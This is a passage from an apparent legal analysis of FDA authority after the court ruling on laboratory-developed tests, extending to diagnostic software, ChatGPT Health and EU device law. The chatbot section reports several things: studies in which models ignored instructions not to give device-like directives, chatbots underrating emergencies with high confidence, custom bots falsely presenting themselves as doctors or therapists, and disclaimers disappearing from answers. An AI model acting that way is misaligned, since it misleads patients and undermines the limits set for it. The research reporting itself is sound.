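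FDA also pointed to a Medicare provision in which Congress seems to assume that the agency has this power. Congress set special payment rules for certain tests offered only by the laboratory that developed them, on condition that FDA has cleared or approved the tests. That condition makes little sense if FDA has no authority over them. But Congress wrote the provision decades after it defined "device" in 1976, so the provision is weaker evidence of what the definition meant at the time.

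### What the ruling left undecided

Jordan did not decide whether FDA's rule was "arbitrary, capricious", the usual ground for challenging an agency's reasoning, so no court has determined whether FDA's evidence of harm justified the rule.

He also didn't apply the major questions doctrine, though he wrote that it supported the same conclusion. If he had, FDA would have had a fair defense. It estimated that private parties would pay an average of $1.17 billion a year, whereas recent cases that relied on economic significance had involved hundreds of billions of dollars in total. It also argued that Congress had never rejected this particular policy. VALID and most of the other failed bills would have set up different systems, so their failure didn't show that Congress opposed enforcing the existing one.

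Judge Jordan defined laboratory-developed tests as those that professionals develop, validate and perform "within a single clinical laboratory", but Papagiannopoulos observes that he didn't explain how his decision would apply if several organizations took part. FDA had been worried about these tests in particular. It could still argue that the ruling doesn't cover a test designed by one company and performed by another, although Jordan's view that testing is a service might extend to that arrangement.

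### Did FDA's long inaction weaken its claim?

An agency doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused, and Jordan based his ruling on the text of the statute. But FDA's long inaction hurt its case in several ways.

FDA lost some of the respect that courts still give to an agency's early and consistent interpretation of a statute. It told the court that its interpretation had been early and consistent. Its 1973 regulations covered diagnostic "systems" without exempting laboratories, and in 1977 it exempted laboratories from registration only if they mainly used devices that others had made. But Jordan found that FDA had claimed no authority over laboratory testing services between 1976 and 1992. FDA's documents from the 1970s support its interpretation, but only by implication, because they didn't exempt all laboratories. A few enforcement actions in those years would have been much clearer evidence.

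FDA's silence also supported the laboratories' reading of CLIA. When Congress passed that law in 1988, FDA had generally left laboratory tests alone for twelve years. Congress saw nobody regulating the tests as devices, so it could easily have believed that no other law covered them. FDA was right that this history differed from *Brown & Williamson*, the tobacco case, which it lost partly because it had told Congress for decades that it lacked authority over tobacco. It had made no such statement about laboratory tests before 1988.

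The criminal-law consequences of FDA's interpretation damaged its case most. Violations of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act can be crimes, and FDA had insisted that offering a test without meeting the device requirements was illegal even while it chose not to enforce them. Jordan reasoned that if FDA was right, tens of thousands of laboratory professionals had been breaking the law for decades, protected only by a policy that FDA could withdraw at any time. He thought it implausible that Congress had intended this. The argument would have had little force in 1977, when there were fewer tests and FDA could have brought laboratories into compliance early, but FDA's interpretation looked more extreme with each year that it did not enforce the requirements.

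Because it delayed, FDA also had to defend its rule under a less favorable legal standard. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* less than two months after FDA published the rule, and Papagiannopoulos thinks the result might have been different under *Chevron*. A formal rule issued in the 1990s or 2000s would probably have had a better chance in court, and a decision upholding it would still stand today.

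It's hard to say whether any of this changed the outcome. A judge who believes "article" excludes laboratory tests would have reached the same result in an early case, unless *Chevron* required him to defer. But FDA had reasonable arguments about the text, and a history of steady enforcement would have made those arguments easier to accept.

FDA had understandable reasons to hold back. The early tests were simple, its staff had other work, and Congress repeatedly asked it to wait. In 2012 Congress required FDA to give notice before issuing guidance on these tests. This gave FDA another reason to move slowly, though FDA also took it as a sign that Congress believed the agency had authority over the tests.

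### After the ruling

Jordan struck down the rule nationwide about five weeks before its first requirements were due to take effect, and the government did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, FDA restored the old definition (*Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, 2025) by removing the words it had added the year before (Gonzalez, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, 2025).

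Papagiannopoulos believes the court's reasoning effectively prevents FDA from trying again without a new law. That is probably true in practice, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind judges in other districts, and no appeals court has considered the question. A future FDA could issue another rule, though the laboratories would presumably sue in Texas again.

By early 2026 Congress had not passed VALID, VITAL or any replacement. No federal agency checks the clinical validity of most laboratory-developed tests. This is a true jurisdictional gap, because FDA cannot act while the ruling stands.

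CMS may have broader authority than it uses. CLIA requires CMS to set standards for "valid and reliable" laboratory examinations, and CMS itself interprets "valid" to mean only analytical validity. It could try to adopt a broader reading, but laboratories would surely challenge it, and a court would then have to decide what Congress meant by "valid" in 1988.

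## Does the laboratory ruling weaken FDA's authority over software?

Judge Jordan ruled in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* that FDA's device authority covers only "tangible, physical products." Many of the medical programs that FDA regulates come without hardware, so a company could argue that its diagnostic program isn't a device. The ruling doesn't go that far, but it gives some support to companies whose software runs only on their own servers, and it probably puts some algorithms that laboratories write for their own tests outside FDA's authority.

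### Footnote 22

FDA itself brought software into the dispute. While it was writing the 2024 rule, laboratories and their allies commented that a device must be something people can touch and hold. FDA replied in the Federal Register that software is a device even though it can't be touched or held, citing a notice it had published in 1987. It also relied on the word "contrivance" in the definition of a device. One dictionary defines that word as "an artificial arrangement or development".

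FDA (2024) told Judge Jordan that it still disagreed that a device must be tangible, but that he didn't need to decide the issue because a laboratory test consists of physical chemicals and instruments. The American Clinical Laboratory Association's *Combined Reply in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called the comparison with software "flawed" and argued that FDA had waived any argument that devices can be intangible. Any waiver applied only to FDA's defense of this rule.

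Jordan dealt with software in footnote 22 of his opinion. *District court strikes down the FDA's final laboratory developed tests rule* (Levenson, 2025) reports that the footnote mentions FDA's view that software can be a device despite being "an intangible thing". Jordan assumed, without deciding, that software may be a device. He treated the copies of software that companies sell as physical, relying on the Supreme Court's decision in *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007).

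That case concerned AT&T's patent on a way of encoding and compressing speech, which a computer running Windows could infringe. Under US patent law, a company can be liable for supplying the "components" of a patented invention from the United States for assembly abroad. Microsoft sent master versions of Windows to foreign computer makers, which copied them and installed the copies. At oral argument in the Supreme Court's 2006 term, Microsoft's lawyer explained that an appeals court had ruled for AT&T because it saw copying as part of supplying software.

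The Supreme Court reversed, holding that software in the abstract is not a component because it is only a set of instructions until someone puts it on a disk or another medium that a computer can read. The components were the installed copies, which foreign manufacturers had made abroad, so Microsoft had not supplied them from the United States.

*Microsoft* helps FDA when a program arrives on a disk or inside a scanner, but a company could use the case against the agency when a hospital downloads the program. The hospital's own computer then makes the copy, so the seller could argue that it supplied only information and that the hospital made the physical article. FDA could answer that whoever sets a device's specifications counts as its manufacturer.

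### Are digital files "articles"?

Jordan also relied on *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), which is less helpful to FDA. ClearCorrect made clear plastic aligners for straightening teeth. Its affiliate in Pakistan designed digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to Texas, where ClearCorrect used them to make the aligners. The International Trade Commission, which can block imports of "articles" that infringe patents, claimed authority over the files. A federal appeals court rejected that claim, holding that "articles" in the Tariff Act means material things and does not include digital data sent electronically.

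Papagiannopoulos lists *ClearCorrect* among the cases that Jordan cited for his reading of "article" in the device definition. The case fits awkwardly with his footnote because its files also ended up as copies on a computer in Texas, yet the court didn't treat what crossed the border as an article. A judge might regard a downloaded program as data by following *ClearCorrect* closely, or regard the installed copy as a physical thing by following *Microsoft*.

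FDA gave two reasons in the Federal Register for not applying *ClearCorrect* to devices. The first is that the Tariff Act does not define "articles" any further, while the device definition lists other terms, including "contrivance". The second is that Congress has since endorsed the view that software can be a device. The second reason is now much stronger than the first, because Jordan rejected FDA's broad reading of "contrivance", as Ropes & Gray notes.

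### What Congress implied in the Cures Act

In 2016 Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device. FDA argues that this exclusion would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device. Congress would also have had no reason to treat software that analyzes medical images differently, or to let the Health Secretary bring excluded functions back under device law.

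Lawmakers do sometimes exclude something from a law only to remove doubt about whether the law covered it. A judge may also give little weight to what a later Congress seems to have assumed, as Jordan did when FDA cited a Medicare provision on laboratory tests. But that provision is a separate payment rule, whereas the Cures Act changed the device definition itself, which a judge has to interpret as it now stands. Zegarelli and Hawana, in *A Texas Federal Court Sides with Laboratories*, add that Congress also recognized standalone software as a possible device in a 2022 law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. Together, these laws make it very hard to argue that software can never be a device.

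The Cures Act's software exclusions don't prove that FDA can regulate every service that uses software. A judge could treat installed programs as devices, which would give the exclusions a purpose, and still decide that a company analyzing scans on its own computers is selling a service. FDA could reply that the exclusions depend on what the software is for, not on how the customer gets it. This suggests Congress didn't think delivery mattered, but it may not have considered the question.

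### Software that stays on the provider's servers

Suppose a hospital uploads a scan to a company's website and gets back a list of suspected tumors. The company's server holds a copy of the program that is physical enough under *Microsoft*, but the hospital never receives that copy. This is a difficulty for FDA because Jordan observed that in a laboratory test "no article of personal property is transferred such that title passes".

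Zegarelli and Hawana, of the law firm Mintz, point out that software customers typically get a license rather than title, especially when the software runs in the cloud. They think the opinion could trigger "massive lawsuits" by companies trying to free medical software from FDA regulation. But the definition of a device doesn't mention sale or title. If FDA's authority depended on the transfer of title, the agency would lose authority over most commercial medical software, including programs that Congress plainly expected it to regulate.

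FDA's arguments about laboratories also apply to software. In its brief, FDA argued that how a company charges for a product doesn't affect whether it is a device, and that a device remains under FDA's authority even if a particular requirement, such as a label on its container, can't apply to it. The agency also argued that "commercial distribution", which triggers premarket notification, includes selling the use of a product as a service. The laboratories replied that the term means transporting and transferring goods. If the laboratories are right, a hosted program could be a device and still not need a 510(k).

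Congress had an example of a remote diagnostic service before it when it wrote the 1976 law. According to the Federal Register, a 1975 Senate report described an operator who examined patients' blood with a wand, metal plates and a machine called the Radioscope. Practitioners paid a fee and received a form listing the diseases each patient supposedly had. The service couldn't distinguish human blood from animal or bird blood, or a living person's blood from a dead person's. FDA cites the report as evidence that Congress wanted it to regulate such services. One commenter answered that the device was the Radioscope itself, rather than the service. Even on that reading, FDA could argue that a server running a diagnostic program is a device, just as the Radioscope was.

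An AI company might also cite FDA's own rules. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Combined Reply Memorandum* (2024) points to a 1977 exemption from registration and premarket notification for clinical laboratories and others whose main job is to provide a service using a device. FDA explained at the time that laboratories "provide a service resulting from the use of a device", and an AI company could describe itself the same way. But FDA reads the exemption as covering only those who use a device that someone else made. Under that reading, the exemption would help a clinic that subscribes to an AI program much more than the company that developed the program.

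Jordan's reasoning fits a fully automated program poorly in another respect. He regarded laboratory tests as services because trained professionals develop and perform them. If no professional looks at the scan, it is hard to call the result a professional service. Courts have also separated medical services from the products used in them, and FDA cites *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014) as an example. In that case, a clinic that processed patients' own stem cells and reinjected them claimed it was practicing medicine, but a federal appeals court held that the cell mixture was a drug.

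### What the ruling binds

The ruling set aside the 2024 rule but did not order FDA to stop regulating anything else. The laboratories had also asked for an injunction against treating their testing services as devices, but Ropes & Gray reports that Jordan denied all relief beyond striking down the rule and returning the matter to the Health Secretary. Other district judges don't have to follow his reasoning, even in his own district. Footnote 22 carries even less weight because Jordan only assumed an answer about software.

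FDA has continued to regulate software. When it removed the rule's text in September 2025, it called the step "ministerial" and did not mention software. FDA treated software as something that can be a device in its July 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, its January 2026 guidance on decision support and its clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor. In the arguments FDA answered in the warning letter, WHOOP disputed the purpose of its blood pressure feature, not whether software can be a device.

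Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for software. Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud, in *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, ask whether FDA now may, or even must, decide differently about software-only products. Covington, which represented one of the parties in the case, lists diagnostic "software as a service" as an open question in *FDA's LDT Rule Struck Down by Federal District Court* (2025), but also suggests that FDA might turn its attention to the software and other products that laboratories use. Papagiannopoulos, writing in 2026, thinks companies could use the ruling in disputes over decision support software and telemedicine platforms. These are predictions about arguments that lawyers might make, and most date from the weeks after the decision.

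### Borderline cases

The table shows which agency would probably have authority in five situations, assuming that a court accepted Jordan's ruling on laboratory tests and that the software has a diagnostic purpose.

| Situation | FDA | CLIA |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory runs its own algorithm on its own sequencing data | Probably not | Yes |
| A company sells laboratories a model that reads pathology slides | Yes | Yes, over the laboratories |
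| A laboratory builds such a model and only uses it in-house | Probably not, but FDA has a fair argument | Yes |
| An outside firm uses AI to interpret a laboratory's data | Probably, but open to challenge | Yes for the laboratory, unclear for the firm |
| An outside firm uses AI to interpret heart scans | Probably, but open to challenge | No |

In genetic sequencing, a machine reads short fragments of a patient's DNA. An algorithm pieces them together, compares the result with a reference and identifies the real differences. If one laboratory develops and performs the whole process, the algorithm is part of a laboratory-developed test under Jordan's definition.

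FDA could still argue that the algorithm is itself a device, because Jordan accepted that the instruments and other tools laboratories use are devices. The laboratories would say that it is part of their testing procedure, like a surgeon's written steps for an operation. An algorithm is also a written series of steps, but a machine carries them out, so a court would have to decide whether it is more like a procedure or an instrument such as a centrifuge.

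Patients can be harmed if the algorithm is wrong. FDA's preamble cites a study by Pfeifer and colleagues in which 19 laboratories used their own sequencing tests to look for cancer-related variants. Only seven reported every variant correctly, and nine made five or more errors. A later reanalysis was more favorable, but still found only eight laboratories with perfect results. The figures in the preamble don't separate software errors from other errors. CLIA's requirement of analytical validity covers errors in identifying variants, but not whether a correctly identified variant predicts how a patient will respond to a drug.

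Ropes & Gray thinks the ruling's logic would still let FDA regulate software that a laboratory distributes to others for use in testing, just as it can regulate chemicals or sample collection kits.

A pathology model that looks for signs of disease in digital images of tissue slides doesn't qualify for the decision support exclusion, because it analyzes medical images. When a company sells the model to laboratories, FDA has authority over the model and CMS, through CLIA, over the laboratories that use it. When a laboratory builds the model itself, it can cite Jordan's comparison with a radiologist. But the X-ray machine in that comparison is still a device, and the model is more like the machine than the radiologist. Even if FDA won that point, it might not be able to require a 510(k) for a model that the laboratory never distributes.

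The outside firm is the hardest case. Zegarelli and Hawana assume that FDA still regulates tests that several organizations develop, while Ropes & Gray thinks it has little room to do so. Both were writing about laboratory tests in general. For a firm that receives only a data file, CLIA may not substitute for FDA oversight, because the statute covers laboratories that examine human samples and the firm can argue that it never handles one. If a court accepted that argument and the firm's argument against FDA authority, neither FDA nor the agency that enforces CLIA could check its software.

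That possibility also gives a judge a reason not to extend the ruling. Jordan relied heavily on CLIA as the system Congress had chosen for laboratories, and no such system exists for companies that use AI to interpret heart scans. A company might try to strengthen its case by having a licensed doctor sign each result, so that the service resembles the radiologist's. State medical boards would then have authority over the doctor but not the software. It is unclear how closely the doctor would have to review each scan for a court to regard the result as the doctor's own work.

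## Is a general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice a medical device?

Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health, and the FDA has so far not regulated these products. The makers say they don't intend them for medical use, which is a fairly strong position for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's position weakened in January 2026, when it announced a version of ChatGPT built for health questions.

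### What OpenAI launched

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and wellness apps, so that the chatbot can draw on their laboratory results, visit summaries and clinical history. OpenAI suggests asking "How's my cholesterol trending?" or requesting a summary of recent bloodwork before an appointment. The product also offers help with diet, exercise and choosing an insurance plan.

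OpenAI first released ChatGPT Health to a small group of users from a waitlist and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI states in its announcement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care but does not replace it.

### The argument that it is not a device

OpenAI's first defense is that it offers ChatGPT Health to help people understand their health and prepare for medical conversations, and doesn't claim that the product identifies anyone's disease. This defense is somewhat persuasive because ChatGPT Health has many plausible uses.

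OpenAI can also say that it provides information, as medical books and websites have long done. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) accepts that some generative AI products need no authorization for this reason. Its example is a product that the maker clearly intends to be informational and that refers people to a professional for personal advice.

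Several of the advertised functions are outside device law for other reasons. Workout advice can fit the exclusion for healthy lifestyle software if it is unrelated to disease, and comparing insurance plans isn't medical.

OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot medical questions. By its own count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. But that figure includes questions about diet as well as symptoms, and it covers use before the health product existed. OpenAI can also argue that knowing about a use is different from intending it, as could the maker of a spreadsheet that some doctors use to calculate doses.

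### The argument that it is a device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued the opposite in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published in May 2026 by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard. They point out that the FDA can look beyond a maker's claims to a product's design and its known use. People will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a mark on the skin. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI doesn't block such use, it has deliberately chosen a design that allows diagnosis.

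A medical website such as WebMD shows every reader the same page, while ChatGPT Health fits its answer to the user's own records, which gives people more reason to trust it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on chatbots and patient information, describes people as starting to think of language models less as health textbooks and more as tools that may influence clinical decisions.

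Martin and Peile's argument is weakest where it infers a company's intent from missing guardrails. Search engines don't stop people from looking up symptoms either. If failing to prevent a use proved that a company intended it, FDA could claim authority over almost any general tool that people use for medical purposes.

FDA would do better to rely on what OpenAI built into the product. Over two years, more than 260 physicians gave OpenAI feedback on the model's answers more than 600,000 times. According to OpenAI, this work shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Deciding how soon a person needs a doctor is triage, which is hard to do without some idea of what might be wrong. OpenAI's marketing also showed users asking how to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*.

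The connected medical records also strengthen FDA's case for jurisdiction. Congress excluded software that stores patient records or displays laboratory results, but it left software intended to interpret those results under FDA's authority. OpenAI advertises help with understanding recent tests. It could argue that explaining what a cholesterol test measures is only general background, but that argument is weaker if the chatbot tells a user what their own rising cholesterol means.

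The exclusion for clinical decision support covers only software for health professionals, so OpenAI can't rely on it for ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health may still not be a device, since a product needs an exclusion only if it meets the definition of a device. But if FDA could show a medical purpose, OpenAI would lack a defense available to companies selling to doctors.

FDA could also return to the theory in its 2025 warning letter to WHOOP about blood pressure estimates, though no court ever tested it. Explaining a patient's abnormal blood test seems at least as close to diagnosis as estimating blood pressure does.

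OpenAI's disclaimer may also be hard to find in the chatbot's answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images. The study came out before ChatGPT Health, and a company can disclaim medical use in its terms without repeating the disclaimer in every answer. But FDA compares a maker's words with its conduct, and an answer that reads like a doctor's opinion doesn't fit the disclaimer well.

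Relying on design evidence gives companies an incentive to skip medical testing. The physicians' feedback probably made ChatGPT Health safer, but it also helps FDA argue that OpenAI had a medical purpose. If a company released a general chatbot with no medical testing, FDA would have less evidence of a medical purpose.

### Can a model's answers make it a device?

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a language model within the limits of unregulated decision support. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, and wrote scenarios from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry.

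At the start of each scenario, the researchers told the model that FDA had not authorized it and that it must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They first asked about preventive care, then asked about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally pressed the model with an emotional appeal. They ran every scenario five times on each model, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the test with 48 examples from FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

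| Request | GPT-4 answers that were device-like | Llama-3 answers that were device-like |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emotional appeal, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Emotional appeal, with FDA's examples | 68% | 76% |

The preventive care figures are based on final answers, so they exclude four cases in which Llama-3, given the basic instructions, began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, adding FDA's examples did not change the overall rates.

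Much of the emergency advice was ordinary first aid, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions might have withheld this advice from someone who needed it. Other advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate, but in their sample answers Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

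The study doesn't show that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was legally a device. Under the statute, that depends on what the maker intended, but the researchers counted an answer as device-like whether or not anyone intended or permitted that use. The result matters more for a company that sells a language model to hospitals and relies on written instructions to keep it within the decision support exclusion. Such instructions weren't reliable in 2024. Newer models may follow them better, but a company would need to test that.

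Some people who adapt ChatGPT make the medical claims that OpenAI avoids. OpenAI runs a store where users can publish customized versions of the chatbot. In September 2024, Chu and colleagues found 1,055 versions there with a health-related purpose, of which 624 used a professional title such as therapist, doctor or nurse in their name or description. One called "AI Cardiologist" offered "heart disease detection, diagnosis, and patient support". The researchers found none of the 1,055 in the American, European or Australian device databases they searched.

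The FDA would have an easier case against the creator of "AI Cardiologist" than against OpenAI, because the creator openly offers diagnosis. But pursuing hundreds of creators one at a time would take a lot of work, and OpenAI could say that the creators' claims are not its own.

### How good is the advice?

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health judges the urgency of medical problems, in a study described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. They used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the conditions to produce 960 responses. Three physicians independently rated the urgency of each case. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated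 the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes what the 52% figure means for ordinary users, arguing that the test's rigid format accounts for part of the failure. The paper compares that format with messages written as a patient would write them, using five leading models and 17 scenarios. It also notes that whoever writes a clinical case has already done the mental work of triage. In that respect the original test may have been too easy, because real patients don't know which facts matter.

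The same limit applies to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), in which every message contained all the facts needed for the right answer. The researchers gave 112 psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots, and the chatbots underrated an emergency 23 times. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 answers and in about 96% of answers overall, so a user couldn't have relied on the confidence rating to spot a mistake.

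*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, identifying the likely condition and deciding what to do. Some had help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used traditional sources such as internet searches. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, the models assessed the scenarios accurately on their own, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the control group.

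This trial tested older models, and its finding that chatbots were no better doesn't mean they were worse. If chatbots were only as risky as search engines, FDA would have a weaker reason to treat them differently. But the trial also shows that a company can't establish that a health chatbot is safe without testing it with the people who will use it, and no regulator requires OpenAI to run such tests.

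### Therapy chatbots and the November 2025 committee

The line between medical and general use is especially hard to draw in mental health. Treating depression is treating a disease, but comforting a lonely person isn't, and a chatbot can do both in the same conversation. The most popular chatbot in Chu and colleagues' survey, with more than 200,000 conversations, was called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)".

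In November 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss AI products for mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*, experts at the meeting asked for a clearer way to separate medical devices from wellness products. They also wanted FDA to distinguish products people obtain directly from those a clinician prescribes and oversees.

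Much of the concern was about products that no clinician prescribes. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reports. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices. They point to documented harms, including suicides. Their approach would stop a company from escaping review by calling its therapy chatbot a companion. Under the current US definition, however, the FDA would still need evidence that the company intended the chatbot to treat a condition or affect the body in some way.

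Limbic, a company that acknowledges a therapeutic purpose, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. It has joined an FDA pilot program that lets participants collect data from real patients without first obtaining premarket authorization. FDA will therefore learn something about Limbic's results, but the maker of a companion chatbot that has similar conversations does not have to give FDA any data.

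FDA has since listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as in development. That guidance may help companies that already accept device regulation, but guidance on evidence wouldn't by itself settle which chatbots are devices. The health department didn't directly answer when MedTech Dive asked whether FDA was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health.

### Has FDA already cleared a medical chatbot?

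In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared its diabetes software. UpDoc described it as the first medical device software with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. But in September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that was "generative AI-enabled".

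FDA's records suggest how to reconcile the two statements. FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and lists it in its database as a drug dose calculator. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health care provider sets the patient's insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking. The software then computes the insulin instructions from the provider's settings.

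The summary describes a "Conversation Service" separate from the "Clinical Service", but never mentions a language model or generative AI. FDA let UpDoc make certain future changes without a new submission, as long as the dosing logic stays "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The most likely explanation is that a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules determine the dose, so the department didn't count UpDoc as a generative AI device. But the summary doesn't confirm that the conversational part uses a language model. The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, believes it does. It also finds that FDA's records support a narrower claim than the one in UpDoc's launch announcement. If Innolitics is right about the language model, the department's statement was too broad when taken literally.

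UpDoc had to test its software with its intended users, and it gave FDA usability studies showing that patients and health care providers could operate it safely. FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", but a provider sets the limits on every dose. A patient can also ask ChatGPT about insulin, but any number in the answer comes from the model, without a provider's limits.

Companies can also add generative AI to a regulated product without a new review. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives personalized wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The company said the feature didn't need a premarket submission.

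### What FDA's leaders have said

On January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI announced its health product, FDA Commissioner Martin Makary grouped ChatGPT with Google as products that only provide information (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, explaining that FDA would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result.

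Makary went further in March, in Healthcare Brew's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency* (2026). He said that society had decided to accept the risk of occasional inaccurate medical information from a Google search or ChatGPT, so that the technology could develop.

Companies can't safely treat Makary's interviews as lasting policy. He resigned in May (Perrone and Kim, *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*, 2026). His successor, Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas, soon backed away from other policies that Makary had issued in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*).

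In August, FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices, but it didn't say which chatbots are devices. FDA wrote only that some or all of the health care uses of generative AI "may not be functions that are the focus" of its device oversight (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA adds that it was not trying to settle whether it needs new legal authority.

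The FDA received hundreds of comments but had not announced a policy as of early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The decision will now fall to new leadership. Diamantas resigned effective December 4, and HHS named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

### A gap in the law or a choice not to enforce it?

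The answer depends on which chatbot is in question, because the makers claim different things.

| Product | Purpose its maker states | Does FDA have authority? |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Insulin instructions for people with type 2 diabetes | Yes, and FDA has cleared it |
| A custom chatbot such as "AI Cardiologist" | Detecting and diagnosing heart disease | Very probably |
| ChatGPT Health | Understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but not diagnosis | Probably over some functions |
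| Ordinary ChatGPT | General use | Doubtful |

With ChatGPT Health, FDA is probably choosing not to use authority it has. Makary talked mostly about which risks to tolerate and whether FDA could keep up with the technology. Those are reasons not to enforce a law, but they don't show that it doesn't apply. FDA's written guidance still treats software that gives patients treatment recommendations as a device, and a chatbot that works from laboratory results and clinical history doesn't fit easily within the exceptions FDA announced in January.

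FDA could still lose in court. OpenAI would point to its disclaimer and argue that it only provides information. It could also cite the Texas laboratory ruling to argue that a chatbot running on its own servers is a service rather than a device. FDA's best chance would be to target only one function, such as interpreting a user's test results.

Ordinary ChatGPT is closer to a true jurisdictional gap. FDA's main evidence would be that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their health, and that may not be enough to prove that OpenAI intends it for medical use. If the agency claimed authority over an entire general-purpose model, it would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

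This difference would limit what FDA could achieve by acting against ChatGPT Health. When someone starts a health conversation in ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI suggests moving it to the health product, which has extra privacy protections. If FDA demanded premarket review, OpenAI could close the health product and let people ask the same questions in ordinary ChatGPT. Users would lose the extra protections, and FDA would have a weaker claim to review the answers.

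## Does European and UK law close the gap?

European Union law covers some AI that US law does not. It does not exempt software that advises doctors, and since August 2025 it has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. But software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and hospitals can build their own software without outside review. The EU has also postponed its main AI rules for medical devices until August 2028, and lawyers disagree about whether its AI Act covers a model that does harm while the developer is still testing it.

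### What counts as a medical device in Europe

No single European agency reviews devices as FDA does. Makers of most low-risk devices declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. For riskier devices, an independent organization designated by a national authority, called a "notified body", must check the maker's work before sale. National authorities then police the market.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, a product is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The intended purpose is the one the manufacturer gives in its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and how a company sells it, but the European definition mentions neither.

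In *Brain Products* (2012), a case under earlier device law, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned BioSemi's equipment for recording electrical activity in the brain. A competitor argued that the equipment needed device certification even though BioSemi did not intend it for medical use.

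A disclaimer on the label doesn't help a company whose advertising contradicts it. But if all the company's statements are consistent with the disclaimer, authorities have less evidence than the FDA would.

### The *Snitem* ruling on software

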